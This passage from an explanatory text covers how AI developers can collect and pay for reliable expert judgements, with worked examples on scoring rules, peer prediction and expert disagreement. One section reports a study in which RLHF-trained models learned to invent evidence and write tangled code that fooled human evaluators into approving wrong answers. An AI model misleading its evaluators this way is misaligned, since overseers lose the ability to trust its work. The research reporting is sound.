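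Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), a team at Alibaba, rechecked the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. They passed 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 undecided. The exam's error rate is lower than these numbers might suggest, because some of the repaired questions had a correct answer and only a faulty explanation. Where the team changed the question or the answer, AI models' scores rose by 30 to 40 percentage points. Part of that rise could be circular, because the experts who made the final decisions could see how often AI models had disagreed with the original key, and so probably looked hardest at the answers that models disputed.

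### When experts agree on a wrong answer

In the flaw-review example, two experts who made exactly the same mistakes would agree on every report, giving a kappa of 1 despite the flaws they both missed. Specialists who trained under the same teachers or learnt the same outdated guideline can come close to this without coordinating.

Experts may also agree on a wrong answer because they rely on the same faulty source. Another question in Humanity's Last Exam asked how long a single-dose ampoule of medicine may be used after opening, and gave one hour as the answer. FutureHouse and an independent expert read the official standard as allowing one hour only for vials and requiring ampoules to be used immediately. FutureHouse thought the mistake might have come from a slide on the California pharmacy board's website, which also misled AI research tools.

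The AI's writing can also mislead everyone who reads it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model for human approval makes its mistakes harder to spot. They used reward models built from human judgements to train one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. They trained another model to write programs and rewarded it when a program passed its two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with simple tests.

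Paid evaluators then judged the models' work from before and after this training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program, which they could run and test. They earned $3 for a correct judgement on a reading question and $1.50 for a wrong one. They earned between $1 and $9 for judging a program, depending on whether they were right and how confident they were.

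Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved their work more often. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% on the reading task, with a reward model made for that task, and from 29.6% to 47.9% on the programming task. Evaluators worked at least as hard on the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds, up from 540) and writing slightly more tests. The reading model had learnt to invent or select evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers, while the coding model wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' tests. Depending on the set-up, between 71% and 90% of the evaluators made more mistakes after the training, so a few gullible people did not cause the result.

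Agreement rates would hardly have registered the change. Suppose two evaluators independently judge a wrong answer on the reading task:

| | Both reject it | Both accept it | Total agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35% | 17% | 52% |
| After training | 12% | 42% | 55% |

They agree about as often as before, but now they usually agree on the wrong verdict.

The models were small, and the evaluators had only minutes. Specialists with more time should catch more mistakes, though stronger models may make mistakes that are harder to spot. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for actual correctness instead, the models' mistakes misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the main cause.

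Evidence from stronger systems is less direct. The First Proof referees and the Olympiad graders found mistakes in some polished AI proofs, but a buyer can't tell from those mistakes how many others went unnoticed.

### When experts are right to disagree

Experts can also disagree without anyone being mistaken, as the three psychiatrists did, and combining their preference labels then loses information. Suppose 60 of 100 lawyers prefer a cautious draft contract and 40 prefer a bolder one. Under the usual reward-model formula, that 60% preference gives the cautious draft a lead of ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 points. If the buyer replaces the 100 votes with a single majority label, training treats the cautious draft as always preferred and keeps increasing its lead.

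Keeping every vote avoids that problem but doesn't show whether the experts hold opposing preferences or share a weak one. Sixty lawyers who always prefer caution and 40 who never do produce the same total as 100 lawyers who each lean slightly towards it. Training the model to serve two different tastes would make sense only in the first case. To tell the cases apart, the buyer needs to record who gave each label and collect several labels from each person.

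Averages also make it hard to compare experts with AI judges. In one study, two AI judges agreed with the experts' average endorsement rating at kappas of 0.63 and 0.65, while the experts agreed with each other at only 0.40. *What Users Cannot See*, which reports these results, warns against concluding that the AI judges were better than the experts, because averaging removes some of each expert's individual leaning. Removing it helps if the leaning is random error, but the buyer loses information if it reflects a considered view.

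Dropping the expert who disagrees most carries a similar risk. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared three Thai bar examiners with three language models on 15 exam answers. One examiner agreed poorly with the other two, with weighted kappas of 0.38 and 0.29. The other two agreed with each other about as well as the models did. But leaving out three contested answers, all to the same question, also brought the full panel's agreement close to that of the models (0.73 against 0.79 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa). The dissenting examiner may have marked that question badly or had a defensible reading of the law. The buyer couldn't tell which from the scores alone and would have to ask for the examiner's reasons.

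Borgohain and Mariathas recommend keeping every physician's verdict, so that a model isn't marked wrong just for siding with a minority. They also propose showing physicians the same case twice. An expert who gives the same unpopular answer both times probably has a different standard, while one whose answer changes is probably unsure or careless. None of the HealthBench physicians graded a case twice, but in an earlier study, pathologists who reviewed the same borderline breast biopsies twice repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time. A buyer can run the same test by mixing a few old items into new work after the expert has had time to forget them.

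## How can a stated probability be rewarded when the answer comes late or never?

A verdict of "flag" or "pass" doesn't show how sure the expert is, and paying for correct verdicts would reward the careful expert in the flaw-review example for never flagging anything. The buyer can avoid this by asking for a probability. An expert who finds signs of a flaw can then answer "47%", and the buyer needs a payment rule that makes this the most profitable answer when the expert believes it.

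### Why honesty pays under a proper scoring rule

Let S(q, y) be the payment to an expert who states the probability q, where y is 1 if the report turns out to be flawed and 0 if it turns out to be sound. In this notation, a proper scoring rule is one whose average payment, to an expert who believes p, is highest at q = p. The quadratic rule, often called the Brier rule, pays one minus the squared error:

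S(q, y) = 1 − (q − y)².

An expert with belief p expects to receive 1 − (1 − q)² with probability p, and 1 − q² with probability 1 − p. The average works out as

p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)(1 − q²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

The expert's answer does not affect p(1 − p), which depends only on the expert's uncertainty. The last term penalizes misreporting and is zero only when q = p. With a dollar at stake, an expert who believes the probability is 47% earns 75 cents on average by saying 47%, 53 cents by saying 0% and 47 cents by saying 100%.

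The logarithmic rule pays ln q if the report is flawed and ln(1 − q) if it is sound. The expected payment is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope, p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above p, so the best answer is again p. These payments are never positive, so the buyer has to add a fixed fee.

The quadratic and logarithmic rules differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. If a report is flawed, an expert who put the chance of a flaw at 1% instead of 10% loses an extra 0.17 under the quadratic rule and an extra 2.3 under the logarithmic rule, where the loss grows without limit as the stated probability approaches zero. The logarithmic rule may suit a buyer who worries about rare disasters, but a single overconfident answer can cost an expert months of pay. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2020) applied the logarithmic rule to real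 forecasts after replacing every 0% with 1% and every 100% with 99%.

With a dollar at stake on each of the 1,000 reports, a careful expert who says 47% for each flag and 2.4% for each pass earns $938 under the quadratic rule. Someone who writes "10%" on every report without reading it earns $910. The careful expert now earns more, which was not the case when the buyer paid a dollar for each correct verdict, but the difference is less than three cents a report. If reading a report takes half an hour of the expert's time, worth $50, the buyer would have to put almost $1,800 at stake on every report to make reading worthwhile.

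### Shaping the rule to reward effort

Most of that $938 pays for knowing that flawed reports are rare, which everyone knew beforehand. Hartline, Li, Shan and Wu study how to choose a scoring rule that rewards the work of finding out more while keeping payments within fixed limits.

In the flaw-review example, the best rule of this kind has the expert say only whether a report is more or less likely than usual to be flawed. An expert who answers "more" receives $1 if the report is flawed and nothing if it is sound. An expert who answers "less" receives a ninth of a dollar (about 11 cents) if it is sound and nothing if it is flawed. On the pile of 1,000, a careful expert earns $170, with $80 from the flawed reports and $90 from the sound ones. Anyone who gives the same answer every time earns $100. The reward for reading is now $70 instead of $28, and no proper rule that pays between nothing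 and a dollar per report can make it larger.

Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, describe the same idea for plain verdicts, where the buyer pays for a correct verdict in inverse proportion to how common that outcome is. The buyer learns less from a verdict than from a probability, because an expert who is 90% sure of a flaw and one who is 15% sure give the same answer. The buyer also needs a good estimate of the 10% base rate.

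### How the incentive weakens in practice

The fine for misreporting is the square of the error, so it is tiny for small errors. An expert who believes 47% and says 37% or 57% loses one cent of the dollar. Any other motive can easily outweigh a cent, such as wanting to look decisive or not wanting to think hard about the last ten percentage points.

Proper scoring rules also assume that the expert cares only about average pay. A cautious expert has a reason to shift their answer towards 50%, because under the quadratic rule an answer of 50% earns 75 cents whatever happens. The shift is proportionally larger for rare events. An expert who believes 2.4% and states it receives almost the full dollar if the report is sound, but only about 5 cents if it is flawed. A standard way to model caution is to assume that satisfaction grows with the square root of the payment. Under that assumption, the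 expert's best answer is about 6.5%, so the buyer would be given a risk almost three times the expert's actual estimate.

Contests let a buyer fix the budget in advance, but they push experts to exaggerate their confidence. Suppose ten experts all believe a report has a 47% chance of being flawed, and the buyer gives a single prize for the most accurate forecast. If nine of them say 47%, the tenth has a one-in-ten chance of winning by agreeing. By saying 0%, the tenth wins whenever the report is sound, which is 53% of the time. A contest over many reports makes extreme answers riskier, but a contestant who has fallen behind may still want to gamble.

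### An experiment in which explaining the payment backfired

To remedy risk aversion, Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, proposed that the expert play for a fixed prize instead of a variable sum. After the outcome is known, a computer draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the expert wins if the squared error is below it. The chance of winning is therefore 1 − (q − y)², the same formula as before. Because the only outcomes are winning the prize or not, even a very cautious expert should want the best chance of winning, and an honest answer gives them that. In Hossain and Okui's experiments, people's answers were closer to the true probabilities than under the quadratic rule, and many economists adopted the method.

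Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, then checked whether the rule makes people honest. They told students at the University of Pittsburgh the chance that a random draw had picked a red urn instead of a blue one, for example 2 in 10, and asked them to state that chance. The students had just heard the right answer and could win $8. Each student did this in ten rounds, and every group heard that an accurate answer gave the best chance of winning. The groups differed in what else they learnt about the payment:

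| What students knew about the payment | False answers, all rounds | False answers when the true chance was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The odds of winning for every possible answer | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same odds, plus a calculator that combined them | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| A short description of the procedure, without odds | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Only that accuracy gives the best chance | 21.7% | 20.3% |

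Students who saw the odds gave about twice as many false answers as students who knew only that honesty was best. The false answers were off by 17 percentage points on average and tended towards the middle. When the true chance was not 50%, 28.3% of answers from students who saw the odds moved towards the middle, against 5.8% from the others.

The odds themselves may explain why. If the true chance of red is 80%, a student who says 80% wins 96% of the time when the urn is red and 36% of the time when it is blue. Saying 70% changes those figures to 91% and 51%. Because red is four times as likely as blue, the overall chance of winning falls, but only from 84% to 83%. The mistake is easy to make because gaining fifteen points seems worth losing five. Students' attitudes to risk did not predict who made it.

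Distorted answers can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition. When participants weren't shown the odds, men rated their chance of winning a tournament 15 percentage points higher than equally able women did. Showing the odds shrank the gap to 4 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A buyer who shows experts the odds may likewise find it harder to tell a confident doctor from a doubtful one.

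Danz and colleagues also asked the students for beliefs they had to work out for themselves, after showing them balls drawn from the chosen urn. People might take more care over such beliefs than over the odd task of repeating a number. The effect was smaller but in the same direction. With the odds on display, 33% of answers were more than 15 points from the correct value, compared with 25–28% in most of the other conditions. The problem is not limited to the binarized rule, since details of the payment also raised false answers under the quadratic rule, from 25.6% to 39.2% when the true chance was not 50%.

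Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, confirmed the pull towards the centre, but only by re-analysing the original data. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared several payment methods online with just asking people what they thought. The methods that in theory reward honesty did not always produce better data, according to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a research blog's account of their study. Danz and colleagues, however, cite earlier experiments in which proper rules outperformed improper ones and paid answers outperformed unpaid ones. The evidence against displaying the odds is stronger than the evidence against paying for accuracy.

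A buyer could tell experts truthfully that honesty maximises their expected pay, describe the procedure in words and offer the formula to anyone who asks. Only one of the 60 students who were not given the details asked for them. But this may not work for long with people who do the job every week. In another group, students learnt their chance of winning only after each round, and the share of false answers rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. Contractors could learn in the same way from their payslips. Danz and colleagues suggest asking coarser questions, with rewards that differ more sharply between answers. Asking whether something is "more" or "less" likely than usual is one such question.

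### Correcting a peer's verdict for its errors

All of these rules eventually need an answer. When none will come, scoring a probability directly against a second expert's verdict instead gives the wrong incentive. An expert who passes a report believes that it has a 2.4% chance of being flawed. A careful second expert will flag it 12% of the time, mostly by mistake, so the first expert would earn the most by saying 12%.

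Surrogate scoring rules remove this distortion. Let e₁ be the chance that the second expert passes a flawed report, and e₀ the chance that they flag a sound one. For any proper rule S, Liu, Wang and Chen pay the first expert

[(1 − e₀)S(q, 1) − e₁S(q, 0)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁) if the second expert flags the report, and

[(1 − e₁)S(q, 0) − e₀S(q, 1)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁) if the second expert passes it.

In the flaw-review example, e₁ is 20% and e₀ is 10%. The payment is therefore [0.9S(q, 1) − 0.2S(q, 0)]/0.7 after a flag and [0.8S(q, 0) − 0.1S(q, 1)]/0.7 after a pass. With the quadratic rule and a dollar at stake, this gives:

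| First expert says | Second expert flags | Second expert passes | Average if flawed | Average if sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −$0.29 | $1.14 | $0.00 | $1.00 |
| 47% | $0.70 | $0.79 | $0.72 | $0.78 |
| 100% | $1.29 | −$0.14 | $1.00 | $0.00 |

Suppose an expert says 0% about a flawed report. The second expert flags it 80% of the time, so the average payment is 0.8 × (−0.29) + 0.2 × 1.14 = 0, which is what the quadratic rule would pay if the buyer knew the answer. The averages match for every stated probability, so experts still expect to earn the most by stating the probability they believe, as under the quadratic rule.

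The correction makes pay more variable. An expert can lose money for a correct answer because a colleague made a mistake, and the buyer may need to add a fixed fee to keep payments above zero. The gap between the payments after a flag and after a pass is 1/(1 − e₀ − e₁) times what it would be if the true answer were known. That is 1.4 times in this example, but five times if the second expert misses 40% of the flaws and wrongly flags 40% of the sound reports. If the error rates add up to 100%, the verdict gives no information and the rule pays nothing.

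The buyer still has to find the error rates, and can do so without knowing a single answer if three experts read every report. In the example, any one of them flags 170 of the 1,000 reports, any two both flag 73, and all three flag 52. Write these shares as α = 0.17, β = 0.073 and γ = 0.0521. The experts' flag rates for flawed and sound reports are then the two solutions of x² − ax + b = 0, where

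a = (γ − αβ)/(β − α²) = 0.9 and b = (αγ − β²)/(β − α²) = 0.08.

The solutions are flag rates of 0.8 and 0.1. To tell which rate applies to the flawed reports, the buyer must also know whether those reports are in the minority. If they are, 0.1 applies to the sound reports, because it is closer to the overall flag rate of 17%. The experts therefore miss 20% of the flaws and wrongly flag 10% of the sound reports, as the example assumed.

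The most important assumption is that the experts' errors are independent given the truth. The items must also be similar enough for error rates to stay the same across them, each expert must treat all items the same way, and there must be many items and many experts. Under these conditions, an expert does best by being honest whatever the others do, as long as the others' reports carry some information. This is a stronger guarantee than most peer prediction rules provide.

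Shared errors can defeat the method completely. Suppose all three experts copy their verdicts from one chatbot that makes the same errors as a careful person. The number of reports flagged by any one expert, by any two together and by all three is then the same, 170, and the equation gives flag rates of 1 and 0. The buyer would conclude that the chatbot never makes mistakes and would pay people for predicting its verdicts. Experts who pass every report unread are easier to catch. Liu and Chen show that when everyone gives the same answer to every item, the estimated error rates add up to 100% and everyone earns zero.

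Liu, Wang and Chen tested their rule on 14 sets of forecasts and quiz answers for which they knew the truth. They calculated each person's surrogate score from other people's answers alone and compared it with the person's real accuracy. With the quadratic and logarithmic rules, the correlation between the two was above 0.8 in nine of the 14 datasets. With proxy scoring, the next best method, it was above 0.8 in at most six. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) explains that a proxy scoring rule treats a summary of other people's forecasts as the outcome, which is valid only if that summary is unbiased. Correlated agreement never reached 0.8, although its inventors did not design it to reproduce a probability score.

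This is good evidence that the scores can identify accurate people when many people answer each question. The smallest dataset had an average of 18 answers per question, and some of the geopolitical datasets had hundreds. HealthBench had two physicians for almost every case, one fewer than the method needs. The test also used existing answers, so it does not show how people would behave if their pay depended on the score. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a project that used surrogate scoring to reward forecasts about scientific claims that might never be checked.

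### Predicting another skilled group's forecast

Reciprocal scoring doesn't need error rates and relies instead on the quality of the forecasters. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) recruit forecasters with good records and divide them into separate groups. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median forecast and earns more when the squared error is smaller. The reasoning is that if the others are skilled and doing their best, an honest estimate of the truth is also the best guess of what they will say.

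Karger and colleagues illustrate the method's weak point with an example. Three forecasters must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each outcome is an equilibrium. But if everyone knows that one forecaster always does the serious modelling, the others have to do it too. The method therefore assumes that the group contains people whom everyone expects to work hard, and that people who work hard arrive at the same answer.

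In the flaw-review example, careful people often arrive at different answers. Suppose an expert flags a report and believes there is a 47% chance it is flawed. If it is flawed, most of a large and careful group will also flag it, and their median estimate will be 47%. If it is sound, most will pass it, and the median will be 2.4%. The expert's best prediction of the median is 0.47 × 47% + 0.53 × 2.4%, or about 23%, so an honest answer of 47% earns less than 23% would. If everyone cares only about the payment and reasons this way, the only stable outcome is for all of them to state the same number whatever they found. *Reciprocal Scoring* avoids this in its formal model by assuming that forecasters start with no expectation about the answer, but reviewers who know that 10% of reports are flawed do have one.

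Karger and colleagues recognise that a forecaster may want to ignore evidence that the others have missed, and they recommend large teams that share information. If each person has a 10% chance of finding a particular fact, the chance that everyone misses it is 0.5% in a team of 50 but 73% on a panel of three specialists. Reciprocal scoring is therefore better suited to questions that people can research from public sources than to spotting a subtle mistake in a proof.

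Their main experiment had 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities for 30 June 2021, including oil prices, temperatures and COVID-19 cases. One group could win prizes for being closest to the real outcomes, and another for being closest to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. A control group could win prizes only by random draw. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for those predicting outcomes, −0.52 for those predicting the panel and −0.34 for the control group. When the researchers scored the whole range of each forecast, not just its middle, the group predicting the panel did slightly worse than the group predicting outcomes (−0.51 against −0.61), but still better than the control group (−0.32).

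Predicting skilled people therefore worked about as well as predicting the truth. But the superforecasters were competing for prizes based on the real outcomes, so the experiment does not show what happens when both groups have only each other to predict, which is the situation the method is meant for.

A second study did have two teams predict each other. In the summer of 2020, about two dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under 13 different policies. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. Despite this agreement, their forecasts of the death toll were too low. The median forecast without new policies was 280,000 deaths in 2020, but almost 379,000 people died. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000 deaths, but 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September. Nobody can check the policy ranking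 this way, because most of the policies were never adopted.

Afterwards, seven of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief. They put the difference at about 15% on average. That is a fairly mild distortion, but these forecasters had reputations for accuracy to protect. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) nevertheless recommends the method for judging long-range risks, where the alternative is often no scoring.

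### Scoring against someone who knows more

The expert in the flaw-review example gained by understating 47% as 23% because the other group did not know what the expert had found. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, address this by scoring people against someone who has more information. Participants state their probabilities one after another, and each can learn from the earlier reports. After each report, the market closes with a fixed probability. Once it closes, the organiser pays all but a few participants according to how close they came to the final report.

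If that final report is r, a participant who said q receives

r ln q + (1 − r) ln(1 − q),

which is the logarithmic rule with r in place of the outcome. The best q is therefore whatever the participant expects r to be on average.

Suppose the first expert flags a report and puts the chance of a flaw at 47%. The second expert sees this figure, reads the report and updates the figure to 88% after finding signs of a flaw, or to 16% after finding none. The first expert thinks there is a 43% chance that the second will also flag the report, so the expected final figure is 0.43 × 88% + 0.57 × 16%, or 47%. Honest reporting is rewarded because the second expert adds to the first expert's evidence instead of replacing it.

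This method depends on the later expert using the earlier report properly. If the second expert ignores it and reports only their own conclusion, the expected final report drops to 22%, and the first expert should say 22%. If the second expert copies the first one's number without reading anything, the first expert does best by claiming to be certain, because a confident forecast that someone copies earns the maximum. Busy contractors might well copy a colleague's number. The random closing time helps by leaving people unsure whether anyone will follow them, but the organiser still has to pay the last few participants by some other method.

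Srinivasan and colleagues support their design with a mathematical argument, but there is little practical experience with it. Lehmann considers the design closer to peer prediction than to a market, and doubts that an ordinary prediction market would work if traders knew it would be settled at its own final price. Such a market would be a bubble, because nothing outside the market would determine its price. Lehmann describes one market on whether scientific studies would replicate, which predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly. The organisers settled it at its final prices because the replications took too long. But the traders had expected to be paid according to the real results, so their accuracy doesn't show that a self-resolving market works.

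The design would also be expensive for expert review. If the market has a one-in-four chance of closing after each report, an average of four people will read each item. At $90 for a doctor's half-hour, that comes to $360 per item before any payment for accuracy.

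## How can one expert's report be scored against another's?

Few buyers can afford four readings of every report, and many want a plain verdict instead of a probability. With only two readings, the buyer can still pay each expert based on how their verdict compares with the other's. In the flaw-review example, the obvious method of paying both experts when they agree rewards them for keeping quiet about flaws.

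### Paying for agreement

The rule that *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) calls output agreement scores a person by the share of questions on which their answer matches someone else's.

Suppose the buyer pays the first expert $1 each time the two experts' verdicts match, and the second expert is careful and honest. Of the 170 reports in which the first expert finds signs of a flaw, the second flags 73, or 43%. The first expert earns an average of 43 cents by flagging such a report and 57 cents by passing it. Over all 1,000 reports, the first expert earns $806 by working honestly. Passing every report unread would earn $830, or $1,000 if the second expert also passed them all.

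The problem arises because flaws are rare. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) describes the same problem on eBay. A customer who has a bad experience with a highly rated seller still expects the next customer to have a good one, so a reward for agreement would discourage the complaint. In the flaw-review example, flagging a flaw becomes the better choice once more than a seventh of the reports are flawed. Even then, the experts would earn the most if they all passed every report without reading it.

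The buyer could instead pay someone to grade the verdicts, as the data companies do with their reviewers. Miller and colleagues object that the buyer would then have to motivate the graders too. They would also rather have the graders judge more of the original items.

### Turning a verdict into a forecast

Their own mechanism, the first to carry the name peer prediction, keeps the plain verdict but changes what it is worth. It has four steps:

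1. Each expert reads the report and sends the buyer a verdict without seeing anyone else's.
2. The buyer picks another expert who read the same report.
3. The buyer turns the first expert's verdict into a forecast of the second expert's. A flag becomes a 43% chance that the second expert also flags the report, and a pass becomes a 12% chance.
4. The buyer pays the first expert for the accuracy of that forecast, using a proper scoring rule.

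With a dollar at stake under the quadratic rule, the payments are as follows:

| First expert's verdict | Second expert flags | Second expert passes | Average after finding signs of a flaw | Average after finding none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | $0.674 | $0.816 | $0.755 | $0.799 |
| Pass | $0.220 | $0.986 | $0.657 | $0.897 |

An expert who hides signs of a flaw by forecasting 12% instead of 43% loses (0.43 − 0.12)² ≈ 0.10, or about 10 cents. Raising a false alarm costs the same. An expert who flags a report earns more if the colleague passes it, because a 43% forecast still means a pass is more likely.

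The experts do not have to calculate any of this. They only have to trust that the buyer will do the conversion properly and that the colleague will be honest.

Experts earn little extra by reading carefully. A careful expert averages 87.3 cents a report, and one who passes everything unread averages 85.6 cents if the colleague is careful. To cover $50 of an expert's time, the buyer would have to put about $3,000 at stake on each report, compared with almost $1,800 if the buyer knew the answers. Miller and colleagues point out that the buyer can multiply all the payments by the same number, or add or subtract a fixed sum, without changing which verdict is best. The buyer could therefore deduct most of the $3,000 as a fixed sum, but payments would still swing with luck. Scoring each expert against several colleagues and averaging the results would reduce these swings but require more readings.

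The method also works if experts report in turn and can see earlier verdicts, but the last expert then has no later colleague to predict. If that expert has no reason to be careful, the one before has nothing reliable to predict, and each earlier expert can lose the incentive to be careful in the same way. Miller and colleagues solve this by scoring the last three experts in a ring. With ten experts, the buyer scores the eighth against the ninth, the ninth against the tenth and the tenth against the eighth, and keeps their verdicts secret until all three have reported.

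But honest work does not pay the most. If every expert passes every report, each earns 98.6 cents, compared with 87.3 cents for honest work, and nobody gains by being the first to flag something. Other scoring rules have the same problem. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, cite a proof by Jurca and Faltings that when two people each give one of two answers to a single question, any rule that makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more.

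### When the buyer's numbers are wrong

To convert a flag into 43% and a pass into 12%, the buyer has to know how one careful verdict predicts another. The buyer can estimate both figures from pairs of earlier verdicts on similar reports, without knowing which reports were flawed. But those earlier experts must have been careful and honest, so the buyer first needs another way to motivate them.

The experts also have to roughly share the buyer's belief about how common flaws are. Suppose an expert who knows the subject well thinks only 2% of these reports are flawed. After finding signs of a flaw, this expert expects a colleague to confirm it only 20% of the time. That is closer to 12% than to 43%, so passing the report pays better. In this example, honesty is the best choice as long as the expert thinks between about 4% and 60% of the reports are flawed. That range is wide enough for a mixed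 set of reports, but a specialist may well put the risk below 4% for a routine report by a reliable model.

Miller and colleagues suggest letting experts state such beliefs before they see the item, so the buyer can use each expert's own figures in the conversion. Experts have a reason to be honest, since a more accurate conversion earns them a higher score. Doing this for every item would take almost as much work as asking for probabilities directly. Differences in taste or strictness need similar treatment, because a harsh reviewer's flag predicts less than a lenient one's.

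*Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) argues that peer prediction is rarely used in practice because the buyer has to know the prior and because dishonest equilibria can pay at least as well as honest ones. Later rules are designed to remove one or both obstacles by asking the experts how they expect each other to answer or by using their answers to many similar questions.

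### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec published the first of these approaches in 2004, under the name Bayesian truth serum. Each expert gives a verdict and also predicts what share of the panel will give each verdict. The buyer doesn't need to know the prior, although the experts still have to share one. Witkowski and Parkes (2014), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, set out how the payment works. It has two parts. The information score for giving the verdict k is

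ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ),

where x̄ₖ is the share of the panel that gave that verdict and ȳₖ is the average share that the panel predicted. The average is a geometric mean, which multiplies n predictions together and takes the nth root. The score is positive when a verdict is more common than the panel predicted, or "surprisingly common". The prediction score is

x̄_flag ln(y_flag / x̄_flag) + x̄_pass ln(y_pass / x̄_pass),

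where y_flag and y_pass are the expert's own predictions. It is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

In a very large panel of careful, honest experts, 80% flag a flawed report and 10% flag a sound one. Those who flag it predict that 43% of the panel will do so, and those who pass it predict 12%. This gives the following information scores:

| The report is | Share who flag it | Average predicted share | Score for a flag | Score for a pass |
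|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 80% | 33% | +0.88 | −1.14 |
| Sound | 10% | 13% | −0.29 | +0.06 |

An expert who finds signs of a flaw thinks there is a 47% chance that the report is flawed. Flagging it gives an expected score of 0.47 × 0.88 + 0.53 × (−0.29) ≈ +0.26, while hiding the signs gives 0.47 × (−1.14) + 0.53 × 0.06 ≈ −0.50. An expert who finds nothing wrong can expect +0.03 from a pass and −0.26 from a false alarm.

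An expert who finds signs of a flaw can expect to earn more by flagging the report, even while thinking that most of the panel will probably pass it. The payment depends on the gap between the panel's verdicts and its predictions of them. The expert expects more flags than colleagues who found nothing do, and so believes that flags will be more common than the panel's average prediction.

The scores also reward reading. Across all reports, a careful expert's information score averages +0.07, while someone who passes everything unread averages −0.06. A panel that agrees to pass everything, and to predict that everyone will, scores exactly zero. But if the buyer gives both parts of the payment equal weight, the honest panel's total also averages zero, because its prediction errors cancel the gain. The buyer has to give the predictions less weight to make honest work pay more than agreeing to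 pass everything.

An MIT laboratory's project page, *Bayesian Truth Serum*, lists medical diagnoses, chess and political forecasts among the subjects to which researchers have applied the method. The second question, which asks experts to predict others' answers, is a drawback for routine annotation. Shnayder and colleagues call such predictions cumbersome to collect and doubt that people are good at making them. An expert who predicts that nobody will flag a report can also face an unlimited penalty if somebody does, as under the logarithmic rule.

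### Truth serum for three experts

Prelec's rule can reward lying when the panel is small, and an AI developer is unlikely to hire a large panel of surgeons for every question. Witkowski and Parkes give an example with three people. The thing they are judging is good with probability 70%. Each person forms a high opinion of it 80% of the time if it is good and 10% of the time if it is not. Someone with a high opinion expects a total score of −0.45 if they report it honestly and about +0.30 if they report a low opinion instead. The panel size needed to make honesty the best choice depends on the prior, which the developer doesn't know.

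Their alternative works with three or more experts if there are only two possible answers. Each expert again gives a verdict and a prediction. To score the first expert's verdict, the buyer starts with the second expert's prediction and moves it up if the first expert flagged the report, or down if the first expert passed it. The size of the move is the prediction itself or its distance from 100%, whichever is smaller. The buyer then scores the result against the third expert's verdict, using the quadratic rule.

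If the second expert predicts 12%, for example, the figure rises to 23% when the first expert flags the report and falls to zero when they pass it. A prediction of 43% becomes 86% or zero. These adjustments are crude, but the quadratic rule gives a higher score to whichever figure is closer to what the first expert believes. An expert who finds signs of a flaw earns 0.81 on average by flagging the report and 0.57 by passing it. An expert who finds nothing earns 0.88 on average by passing it and 0.83 by flagging it. Each expert also earns a quadratic score for their own prediction.

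However, this rule still rewards experts who all stay silent. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) note in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* that people who all give the same answer every time earn the highest possible reward under it. If all three experts pass every report and predict no flags, each receives the maximum on both scores.

Witkowski and Parkes have also developed a version in which the experts need not share a prior. Each expert makes one prediction before examining the item and another afterward. A buyer of expert reviews can ask for the first prediction before the expert opens the report. An opinion poll can't do this, because people already hold their opinions when the pollster arrives.

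### Subtracting the agreement expected anyway

Dasgupta and Ghosh take the other approach and use the fact that annotators answer many questions. Two experts who pass everything agree on every report, but they would agree just as often if the buyer compared their verdicts on two different reports. Careful experts agree more often on the same report than on different ones. The buyer can pay for that difference:

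1. Give two experts a batch of similar reports, with at least one in common, and shuffle the order.
2. After both have finished, pick a report that both read. Add a dollar if their verdicts match.
3. Pick a different report for each expert. Subtract a dollar if the verdict of one expert on one report matches the verdict of the other on the other.
4. Repeat this for every report they have in common and add up the results.

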